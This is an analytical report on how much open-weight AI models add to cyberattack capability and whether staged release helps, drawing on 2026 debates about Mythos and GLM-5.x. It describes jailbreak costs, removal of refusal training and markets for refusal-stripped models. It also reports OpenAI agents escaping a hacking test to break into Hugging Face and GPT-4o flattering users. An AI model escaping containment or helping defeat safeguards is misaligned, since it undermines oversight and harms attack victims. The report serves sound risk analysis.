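# Open-weight AI models and cyberattacks: how much they add, and whether staged release helps

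## Open-weight models, cyberattacks and the meaning of marginal uplift

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and the public can use it only through the developer's service. Attackers use AI models to write fraudulent emails, imitate voices and faces, and search software for flaws. Researchers and governments disagree about how much open-weight models add to what criminals and hostile states could do without them, and about whether delaying the release of the weights helps. Much of the disagreement arises because people often compare the same model with different things, and so quote very different figures for it.

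### What changes when the weights are public

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are adjusted during training and hold what the model has learned. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 contributing experts. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending and pays only for the hardware to run them. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term usually implies that the training code and data are available too, and most developers don't release those.

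Most safeguards against misuse sit outside the weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) treats safety measures as an attribute of the whole system, which includes the interface and any content filters as well as the model. A developer that runs its own service can vet its customers and turn some away. It can filter requests and answers, monitor accounts for abuse, limit their usage and close those that break its rules. It can attach watermarks or other labels to generated text, sound and pictures. If the model proves faulty, the developer can repair it for every user at once or take it offline. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer count on any of these measures. It can publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues,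 2026) notes that users can trivially disable them.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate how releasing a model's weights removes the developer's ability to recall it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was drawing more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, and the company cannot recall those copies. A hosting site can delete a model, which deters many casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can still run and share it.

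Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that does remain when the weights are released, but it is fragile because further training can undo it. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered for that purpose. Attackers don't each need the skill to do this themselves. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that one professional team can remove a model's refusal training and republish the model for everybody else.

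Still, open-weight and closed models differ less than this suggests. The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the added danger at the frontier. Many people use a copy on a commercial hosting platform, whose operator knows which models it serves and could work with the developer to monitor them. The safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. Users talk the models out of their refusals, and some fine-tuning services have let customers override a hosted model's guardrails. Open-weight models also help defenders, who can adapt them and run them on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone.

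### Where phishing, deepfakes and exploits fit

In most intrusions, the attacker chooses and studies a target, gets in, moves through the network towards something valuable, and then takes money or data. Security specialists divide this sequence in different ways. *Common cyber attacks* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2016) uses four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses an older seven-stage "cyberattack chain", which divides the middle of the sequence further, with separate stages for installing malicious software and for controlling it remotely.

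Attackers use phishing mostly to gain initial access. They send messages meant to trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Some campaigns message large numbers of people indiscriminately. In spear-phishing, the attacker researches a chosen person and tailors the message to them, so a tool that speeds up this research also makes the phishing faster.

Deepfakes are AI-generated sound or pictures that show people saying or doing things they never said or did. They can help an attacker get in, for example by using a synthetic video to pass an identity check. Bengio and colleagues list this among confirmed uses of AI. But a deepfake can also let an attacker skip the middle of the sequence. If a clerk believes that the finance director is on the line and transfers the money, the attacker has stolen it without entering the network.

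An exploit is working code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. Attackers use exploits to get in and often to move between machines. A zero-day is a flaw with no published fix, while an N-day has a published fix that some users have not installed. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. NCSC noted in 2016 that zero-days were selling for hundreds of thousands of pounds, and that specialised attack tools usually become off-the-shelf ones after their discovery, sometimes within days. Attackers tend to try the off-the-shelf tools first. Attackers can therefore already do a lot without AI, and any estimate of what AI adds has to use that as its baseline.

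### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's speed, cost or success from using a given tool, compared with what the attacker could do without it. It differs from raw capability, which is what a model can do under test, for example in hacking competitions or on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for multi-step attacks. A high-scoring model may add little for an expert who already has an equally good tool, while a mediocre model may greatly extend what a beginner can do. Test results can also mislead because, as Bengio and colleagues report, success at finding flaws in source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), companies' own danger thresholds often do not specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model. A test without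 experts can understate the risk.

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers carry out the same kinds of attacks faster and in greater numbers. Throughput uplift is easier to quantify.

In a hypothetical case, a fraudster needs 20 hours to prepare a phishing campaign by hand and 4 hours with existing tools such as templates and translation software. An older open-weight model reduces the time to 2 hours, and a newly released one reduces it to 1.5. All four campaigns are equally convincing.

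| Baseline | Hours at baseline | Uplift from the new model | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 | about 13 times | 18.5 |
| Existing tools | 4 | about 2.7 times | 2.5 |
| Older open-weight model | 2 | about 1.3 times | 0.5 |

All three figures are correct, so a newspaper could use one to report that the new model makes phishing 13 times faster, and its developer could use another to reply that it makes almost no difference.

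Uplift can also be measured against a closed model that the fraudster can already use. Suppose the closed model does the job in 1 hour when its provider does not interfere. The new open-weight model is slower, so it provides no uplift. Now suppose the provider blocks one campaign in four, each time after an hour's work, and the fraudster starts again with the older open-weight model. The average time rises to 1.5 hours, the same as with the new model. If the provider blocks half of the campaigns, the average is 2 hours and the uplift is back to 1.3 times. It goes no higher, because if the provider blocked more than half, the fraudster would do better to use the older open-weight model from the start. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the uplift from a new open-weight model, up to a limit set by the open-weight models already in circulation.

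Preparing the messages is also only part of the crime. If getting through the network and extracting the money take another 60 hours, the whole attack falls from 80 hours by hand to 61.5 with the new model. That is an uplift of 1.3 times, measured against the same baseline that gave 13 times for the phishing alone. This is why Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers, and measure how much AI reduces those requirements.

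Marginal risk is the extra expected harm from releasing a model, compared with a world where nobody releases it but existing tools remain. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave the idea its usual form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They considered how much open models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search, and gave a six-step method for assessing this. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a broad consensus on judging openness by marginal risk, and noted that a release may lower a given risk as well as raise it.

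Saving the fraudster time does not necessarily increase harm. In a 40-hour week, the fraudster can prepare 20 campaigns with the older model and about 27 with the new one. If email filters catch the additional seven, victims lose nothing more, but if the filters catch none, the added loss depends on how much each campaign takes. For the same reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks adds far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Phishing is common, so even a modest percentage increase can mean many more victims.

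Developers do not agree on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several candidates, including human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to competitors' models in some form. The meaning of "marginal risk" also varies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses it for all the risk that AI adds compared with a world with no significant AI use, which is much closer to the 13 in the example than to the 1.3.

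OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss shows why the choice of baseline matters. The company's researchers put extra emphasis on comparison with existing models because a developer can do so little after releasing weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's closed o3, used as an upper bound on what an attacker might get out of a closed model. The comparison with o3 corresponds to the case above in which the provider never blocks anyone, so it makes the baseline as strong as possible and the open model's added risk correspondingly small.

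A baseline that includes the latest models has another weakness because it shifts with each new release. In the example, existing tools cut the time by a factor of 5, the older model by a further factor of 2 and the new one by a further 1.3, which multiply to the same 13. Nine successive releases that each cut the time by a quarter would also take the job from 20 hours to 1.5, and each developer could truthfully report a small uplift over the previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger in general terms and asks developers to state whether their baseline is a world before modern AI or the riskiest models already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects earlier open-weight releases as a baseline for new ones.

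That rejection seems too strong for a single release decision. A developer choosing whether to publish a model can change only what that model adds, since older models will stay in circulation either way. But a regulator, or a bank planning its defences, faces the accumulated uplift from all models, so for them the informative comparison is with a world before AI. It would be a mistake to cite one model's small addition as evidence that the total is small.

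### The range of release options

Publishing weights is one choice among several. Tse and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues both describe a spectrum, whose main steps are these:

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The developer's own staff | Everything |
| Vetted access | Selected security teams, researchers or auditors | Admission, monitoring and withdrawal |
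| Public hosted access | Anyone, through an app or a programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning | Filters, monitoring, account bans and repairs |
| Controlled download | Approved users, who receive the weights | The choice of recipients, but not what happens to their copies |
| Delayed weights | Vetted or hosted users first, anyone later | Everything until the weights are out, then very little |
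| Immediate publication | Anyone, from the first day | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |

In a staged release, a developer moves through such steps over time, as Z.AI did with its model GLM-5.3 in 2026. The developer can only move toward greater openness, because it cannot close a model once it is open.

The main security argument for going slowly is that it gives defenders a head start, a period when they have a capability that attackers do not yet have. Its length depends partly on other developers, because a rival may publish an equally able model in the meantime. Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) that a UK government analysis put the open-closed lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, at four to seven months for cyber abilities. The usefulness of a head start also depends on the patch gap,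 the delay before organisations install a fix. Three months may be long enough to find a flaw and write the fix, but that does little for an organisation that takes six months to install it.

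## The view that open release adds little risk

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete exploits without human help. The company gave it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and commentators began to ask what would happen if criminals could download a similar model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered on 6 October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He wrote that if the Mythos weights had accidentally become public in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Security incidents would clearly have increased, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He reprinted the post's central passage later that month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

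Lambert pointed to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai that he considered as capable as Mythos. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, and six weeks later Lambert saw little public sign that much had changed. He said the people raising the alarm had "effectively been making a falsifiable prediction" that current open-weight models would cripple "our cyber infrastructure" and do substantial harm of a kind AI had not caused before. On the evidence he had, he thought they were "set up to be wrong".

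Four claims support this conclusion: attackers have other tools, AI often speeds up a step that was not holding them back, defenders gain from the same models, and earlier warnings did not come true. People who accept one of these claims do not always accept the others. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, agrees that defenders need better models but thinks open-weight models help attackers a great deal.

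### What attackers could use instead

Withholding one more model may do little to hinder attackers who already have off-the-shelf exploits, phishing templates and closed AI models. Some of those closed models are easy to misuse. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (wordings that get past a model's refusals on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Attackers can also use earlier open-weight models instead. Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had caught up with the most advanced ones by June 2026.

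However, a closed model is a poor substitute for an open one when an attacker needs secrecy, because the provider keeps logs that investigators can later use to learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, compares using a closed model to "hiding in a panopticon" and thinks the lack of secrecy limited attackers' use of AI agents. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 removed this obstacle for attackers, because they could run the model privately on eight high-end processors.

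Attackers gave up little ability by switching to GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that it matched leading US models at investigating incidents and finding software flaws in tests by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep, and cost roughly half as much to run as comparable closed models. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports a similar contrast for the later model. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI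 is not part of Anthropic and found a similar difference.

The argument from substitutes is stronger for a model that resembles an open-weight one already in circulation than for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability. Saxe describes GLM-5.2 as the first that people widely accepted as able to carry out long tasks on its own. Attackers already had GLM-5.2 when Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about two months later, so the newer model added less than a comparison with closed models alone would suggest. Fasano and colleagues still judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors.

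### Which step holds attackers back

Lambert illustrates the second claim with an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. He accepts that this could have serious consequences, but argues that a criminal would still have to put the site where victims would find it, and that finding the exploit is "only one step in a multi-stage process". Defenders can also interrupt the other steps. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports that security experts think familiar controls can largely contain the threat from AI agents.

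Slowness at one kind of task can cancel out much of the time an AI system saves on others. Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, describe a comparison of their AI system with human experts on 54 hacking-competition challenges. The system was 774 times as fast as the humans at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code, and 938 times as fast at digital forensics. Over the whole set it was only 11 times as fast. It was slower than the humans at exploiting flaws in programs, and those challenges took up 88% of its running time.

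In that 2025 comparison, the system was worse than people at building exploits, but Mythos and GLM-5.3 have since become good at it. A model that seems harmless because attackers are stuck at another step can become useful to them once another tool handles that step.

Saxe writes that most of the criminal economy "isn't bottlenecked by any one task". He expects attackers to manage teams of agents that break into a network, stay there and spread through it, and to use the same models to write malicious software and keep long-running scams going. Help with more of the tasks in an attack can greatly increase the total uplift. In the hypothetical fraud described earlier, a model that sped up only the phishing cut the attack from 80 hours to 61.5, an uplift of 1.3 times. If the model also halved the remaining 60 hours, the attack would take 31.5 hours, an uplift of 2.5 times.

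The cost of running the models is also disputed. In April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert guessed that serving a model of Mythos's size would take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 processors, at roughly $10,000 a day. He thought release would give the best attackers more powerful tools but "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". He warned readers not to treat the figures as fact. Even if they are right, a successful ransomware gang could probably afford $10,000 a day, though a teenager could not. Saxe's figure of eight newer H200 processors is for GLM-5.2, a less capable model than Mythos, and he expects compressed versions to need even less hardware. He also predicts an underground market in hosted open-weight models, which would mean criminals didn't need their own hardware. Some of this trade already happens openly.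 The notes to *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), a podcast by Lambert and Florian Brand, link to companies that sell access to models with their refusals removed.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts that the familiar controls will hold. Organisations usually layer their protections so that an intruder who gets past one meets another. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises Lohn's concern that this layering breaks down against attackers who can adapt and operate at large scale. If an agent can keep trying each layer with little effort, extra layers delay an attack less than they used to.

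### Defenders outside the vetted programmes

Hugging Face, the model-hosting company run by Clem Delangue, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during what The Next Web calls "OpenAI's breach". It had first tried a commercial frontier model, but that model's safety guardrails got in the way, according to CEPA, a think tank. GLM-5.2 then worked where the commercial model had not. Delangue argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher behind the newsletter The Batch, called the attack accidental and said it showed that "open models actually make cyber defense easier".

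Vetted access reaches few organisations. After a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak, Anthropic took Mythos 5, a later version of the model, offline for about two weeks in June 2026. The government then let it restore access to roughly 100 vetted US organisations, mainly infrastructure operators, federal agencies and security firms, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. A small hospital or a company outside the US would have had little chance of getting access, but either could download GLM-5.2. Lambert had argued in April that relying on one private company to secure essential international infrastructure "is not a tenable equilibrium".

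Saxe is angrier about the restrictions than Lambert is, but he draws a different lesson from them. Mythos ran on private servers, where staff watched for misuse around the clock. Frontier models had also been finding flaws, and defenders had been fixing them far faster than attackers were exploiting new zero-days. In his view, the authorities had therefore withheld the model that was easier to supervise, just as attackers gained one that nobody could supervise. He wants corporate security teams and their suppliers to have the best models, including closed ones, even if some attackers get access as well. This is an argument for giving more defenders access to closed models, and it doesn't support the claim that open weights are low-risk.

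The Hugging Face case can be read the same way. The company needed a capable model that would not refuse to help, and a closed provider could have supplied one by relaxing its guardrails for a verified customer. The case is also only one incident, at a company with far more AI expertise than most victims of cybercrime.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the judgement of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that "Defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can", although the centre adds that they can still do much with AI agents. Opponents of restriction reply that the real problem is how slowly hospitals adapt, and that keeping models closed does nothing to fix it. The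 Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on denying models to bad actors may draw money and attention away from upgrading the systems they attack. That is a good reason to spend more on defence, but hospitals may still be worse off if weights are released before their systems are upgraded.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

If AI helped defenders at least as much as attackers, open release could leave the balance between them unchanged or even improve it. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Potter and colleagues (2025) argue that frontier AI has a stronger effect on attack than on defence. Balassone and colleagues (2025) tested the question and found no statistically significant advantage for attackers when defenders also used AI. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say this result refutes Potter and colleagues' claim. They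 are not neutral, because Balassone is one of their co-authors and most of the group work at Alias Robotics, which develops AI models for security.

"Refute" is too strong. A test that finds no significant advantage does not show that the two sides are equal, since it may have been too small to detect a difference. The result also depends on a condition that is in dispute, because Papadatos and the NCSC doubt that defenders will use AI as quickly or as freely as attackers do. Both findings could be right, since AI may give attackers no edge over defenders who use it but still help attackers overall because so many defenders do not. An open release gives everyone the model on the same day, so the side that is slower to use it is exposed until it catches up.

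The balance probably also varies by task. A broad review of cybersecurity that CSET describes alongside Lohn's article examined whether AI would help attack or defence, and found many answers.

### The disasters that did not follow

Lambert bases his fourth claim on history. He wrote in April that people described open-weight models as extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that both waves of alarm "came and went". But he treated Mythos as a harder case because the earlier fears were more hypothetical, while the weakness of computer infrastructure is "far more tangible". He allowed that cyber abuse might be a red line beyond which releasing a more capable open-weight model becomes "morally grey".

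In October, Lambert ascribed to his opponents a prediction stronger than most of what they had said. When critics objected, he collected examples. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written only that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". Lambert thought the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more reasonable because he predicted "chaos". None of the three quotations gives a date, so six weeks of quiet could not have proved them wrong.

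Six weeks is also short compared with other people's forecasts. In *The Hackening*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes an October conference where many participants expected the internet to become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures began soon afterwards. On 29 October, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #192* that most of the important hacks so far had come from red teams and white hats, who break into systems to get them fixed. There had been no major damage, but he wrote that "We are playing on borrowed time".

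A more serious problem is that Lambert used events after August to judge what would have happened in April. In between, defenders used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3's weights did not come out until four and a half months after the Mythos announcement. An accidental release in April would have given attackers the same ability before defenders had done most of that work. The restriction that Lambert considered unnecessary may therefore have contributed to the calm after August. Lambert himself said in April that a major uncertainty was how much people could fix during months of private access.

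He had also been counting on open models to trail closed ones by longer than the 4 to 7 months that AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, later measured for cyber abilities. In April he called a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing".

Lambert revised his position on 30 October. In June, Lambert and Xu (2026) had described open source without qualification as "safe, secure" in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. Lambert now wrote that he largely stood by his October post but was "nervous about it", and that he was not a cyber expert. He admitted that he should have explained what he meant by "fine", and was no longer sure the word suited an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also said he should have given more credit to those in the AI safety community who had soberly predicted a new era of instability. He did not withdraw the claim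 about acceleration. He distinguished between technology companies having to "work extra hard to keep us secure" and public infrastructure "actually going down". He judged that the chaos had so far been limited to those who run large digital products, but added that this "could change".

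## The view that open release adds serious risk

On 17 August 2026, eight days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned in *The Defender's Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but his post linked to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. Lambert also expected acceleration but thought companies could absorb it. People who share Brockman's concern think the harm will be much greater, because publishing such a model gives many more people an expert's help at a low price, nobody monitors how they use it, and the release can't be reversed.

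Anthropic, which published its own criticism of GLM-5.3 on 29 September, and OpenAI both sell closed models that compete with Z.ai's. Brockman's post also recommends OpenAI's security products. But the UK government's AISI and the non-profit SaferAI, which sell no competing models, raise similar concerns. Z.ai itself warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Although Z.ai had a commercial reason to make its model sound capable, it had little reason to make it sound unsafe to publish.

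These critics would still allow some open release. OpenAI has published open-weight models itself, and AISI values them for research and private use. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", a limit that would leave most models unaffected.

### A decision that nobody can reverse

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses control of the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that this creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" if the model has dangerous abilities. The permanence also benefits honest users, because no provider can change or discontinue a model they depend on.

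An open release cannot be undone, which matters most when a developer has misjudged its model. Brockman admits that OpenAI made this mistake. In the summer of 2026, its agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, using previously unknown flaws and leaked login details. OpenAI then began tightening its safety requirements. It could still do this because it had not published the models. Z.ai also misjudged its model. It trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended.

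A hypothetical case shows the value of being able to wait. Suppose a developer expects its model to bring 20 units of benefit a month for two years, but sees a 10% chance that it will also do 100 units of harm a month. Publishing at once has an expected value of 10 units a month, or 240 in total. If three months of restricted testing would reveal whether the model is harmful, the developer could wait, publish only if the model proved safe, and expect 378 units (a 90% chance of 21 months at 20 units each). If the tests didn't show whether the model was harmful and the developer published anyway, it would expect 210 units, 30 fewer than from publishing at once.

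The argument therefore supports waiting when the developer can learn something in the meantime. Tests with vetted partners can reveal a lot about what a model can do, but less about what criminals would do with it. The harm may also fade, even though release is irreversible and copies of the weights will remain. Those copies become less useful to attackers as companies fix the flaws that the model can find, and they add little once a better open-weight model comes out.

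### Attackers out of sight

No provider can monitor or ban an attacker who runs a model privately. The victim therefore loses any chance of a warning from the provider, which might notice the attacker first and see that the same person is pursuing other targets. The victim's security team can still see what happens inside its own network, so Travis Lanham, a founder of the security company Armadin, went too far when he told Axios that such an attacker can "operate with zero visibility to any provider or defender".

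Criminals who host a model themselves also no longer need some of their suppliers. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security firm Halcyon, told Axios that hackers had been buying malicious models, jailbreaks and stolen access keys from one another. With GLM-5.2, they can build their own versions of these tools.

The lack of monitoring also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Saxe cites two reports in which Anthropic described people using AI agents to carry out much of an attack. Anthropic could investigate those cases because the attackers were using Claude. Developers have no such usage records for self-hosted models, so an absence of reported cases is weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models than for closed ones. This weakens Lambert's argument from the lack of reported cases in the weeks after GLM-5.3's release.

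### Cheap attempts

An attack is worth attempting when the takings from a success, multiplied by the chance of success, exceed the cost. Suppose a successful attack on a small company would bring in $10,000. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete one of its simulated attacks on a corporate network. At an assumed $100 an hour, that comes to $2,000, so the attacker would have to succeed one time in five to break even. An attempt with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, so one success in about 217 attempts would be enough.

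The odds of success in a real attack are unknown. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the simulated attack, which began with the attacker already inside a network that had no active defenders. Still, low costs could make it worthwhile to attack organisations too small to interest an expert.

Attempts can be cheap with closed models too. The same attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so an attacker would break even if about one attempt in 118 succeeded. But someone who makes hundreds of attempts through Anthropic's service gives the company hundreds of chances to notice. The cost argument for restricting open weights therefore depends on how well companies can detect such misuse.

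### When a model supplies the expertise

Criminals who wanted a new exploit used to need the money to buy one or someone with the rare skill to build it. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic are concerned about GLM-5.3 because it can build exploits from start to finish without human help. If they are right, the number of capable attackers depends more on how many people can run the model than on how many experts there are. Lanham thinks even GLM-5.2 can help intruders after they break in, by finding routes through a network and combining flaws "the way an elite human attack would".

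Open-weight models do not have to match the best closed ones to be useful to attackers. OpenAI argued in its cybersecurity action plan that "even capable mid-tier systems can provide meaningful operational advantage", because so many organisations use outdated or poorly patched software. It went further in a later text about its automated defences, *The defender’s window is closing*, which stated that agents can already run long cyber operations on open-weight models.

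Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security was less impressed, telling Axios in June 2026 that much of the AI-generated malicious software and many of the exploits that researchers had seen in real attacks "just aren't that good right now". He thought few attackers yet had the skill to greatly expand their operations with AI. The following month, US and UK government testers found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 exploit-building tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat".

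Both assessments came before GLM-5.3, which more than doubled its predecessor's score on the same benchmark, so neither provides much evidence about that model. Baker's point about skill could remain true for longer, because someone still has to choose targets, direct the agents and collect the money. But far more people could probably learn to do that than could learn to write exploits.

### How safeguards compare

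Much of this case depends on closed models helping attackers less readily than open ones do. In the tests by Fasano and colleagues described earlier, the attacks that usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards never succeeded against Claude's. Those attacks used simple techniques, so the result does not show how well Claude would resist a more skilled attacker.

SaferAI found a similar contrast between Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks that could serve either research or harm. Papadatos summed up the difference as "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", according to The Next Web. A model slightly behind the leaders can be more dangerous if it refuses fewer requests. Opus's refusals would also obstruct a defender, as a commercial model's guardrails did when Hugging Face was under attack.

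The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got more mixed results. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. It still refused most of them when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the 10 exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it.

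Both evaluations can be right if SaferAI's tasks were closer to CAISI's exploit-building tasks than to its openly malicious requests. A criminal and a professional security tester may need the same exploit, so the request itself does little to distinguish them. The provider of a closed model can also check who the customer is and what else the account has done.

Some open-weight models refuse very reliably. *aiXamine* (2026) rated models out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks in general, not just those related to hacking. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5, compared with 98.5 for Claude-4.5, 90.2 for GPT-5 and 70.4 for Gemini 3. Developers can evidently train strong refusals into a model before they publish it.

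These scores measure resistance to cleverly worded requests, but someone with the weights can remove the refusal training itself. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, and AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. Qwen's high score suggests good protection against casual misuse, but much less against a determined attacker.

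### Weak safeguards on closed models

Attackers can get past closed models' safeguards too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Xander Davies reported that his team could break every frontier system it examined, although open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise. Far.ai's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four closed models using the same attacks on each. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given field.

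| Closed model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber, $58 for all fields tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

The estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. An expert could find many more jailbreaks than the hundreds that Far.ai found in Grok and Gemini. The main objection to singling out open-weight models is that attackers can try one model after another, so Claude's strong safeguards do little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok.

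The usual reply is that a closed developer can repair the flaw for all its users at once. Far.ai says that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. Davies reported that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. But this helps only if developers make the repairs. Easy jailbreaks still worked on Grok and Gemini when the defences were already known, which suggests that some developers had not made the effort.

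A jailbroken closed model is also a less complete substitute for an open-weight model than the prices suggest. Far.ai measured whether models would answer harmful requests. Getting those answers is easier than getting an agent to complete a long intrusion, which the provider can interrupt at any point.

The marginal risk of an open release depends on how strong closed models' safeguards are over the whole period after the release. Suppose a new open-weight model makes 10 more successful attacks possible each month than older open-weight models do. If a poorly guarded closed model would make 8 of those possible anyway, publication adds only 2 a month. If the closed model's developer repairs its safeguards after three months, publication adds up to 10 a month from then on.

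| Events after publication | Attacks added by publication in the first year |
|---|---|
| The closed model stays poorly guarded | 24 |
| Its developer repairs it after three months | 96 |
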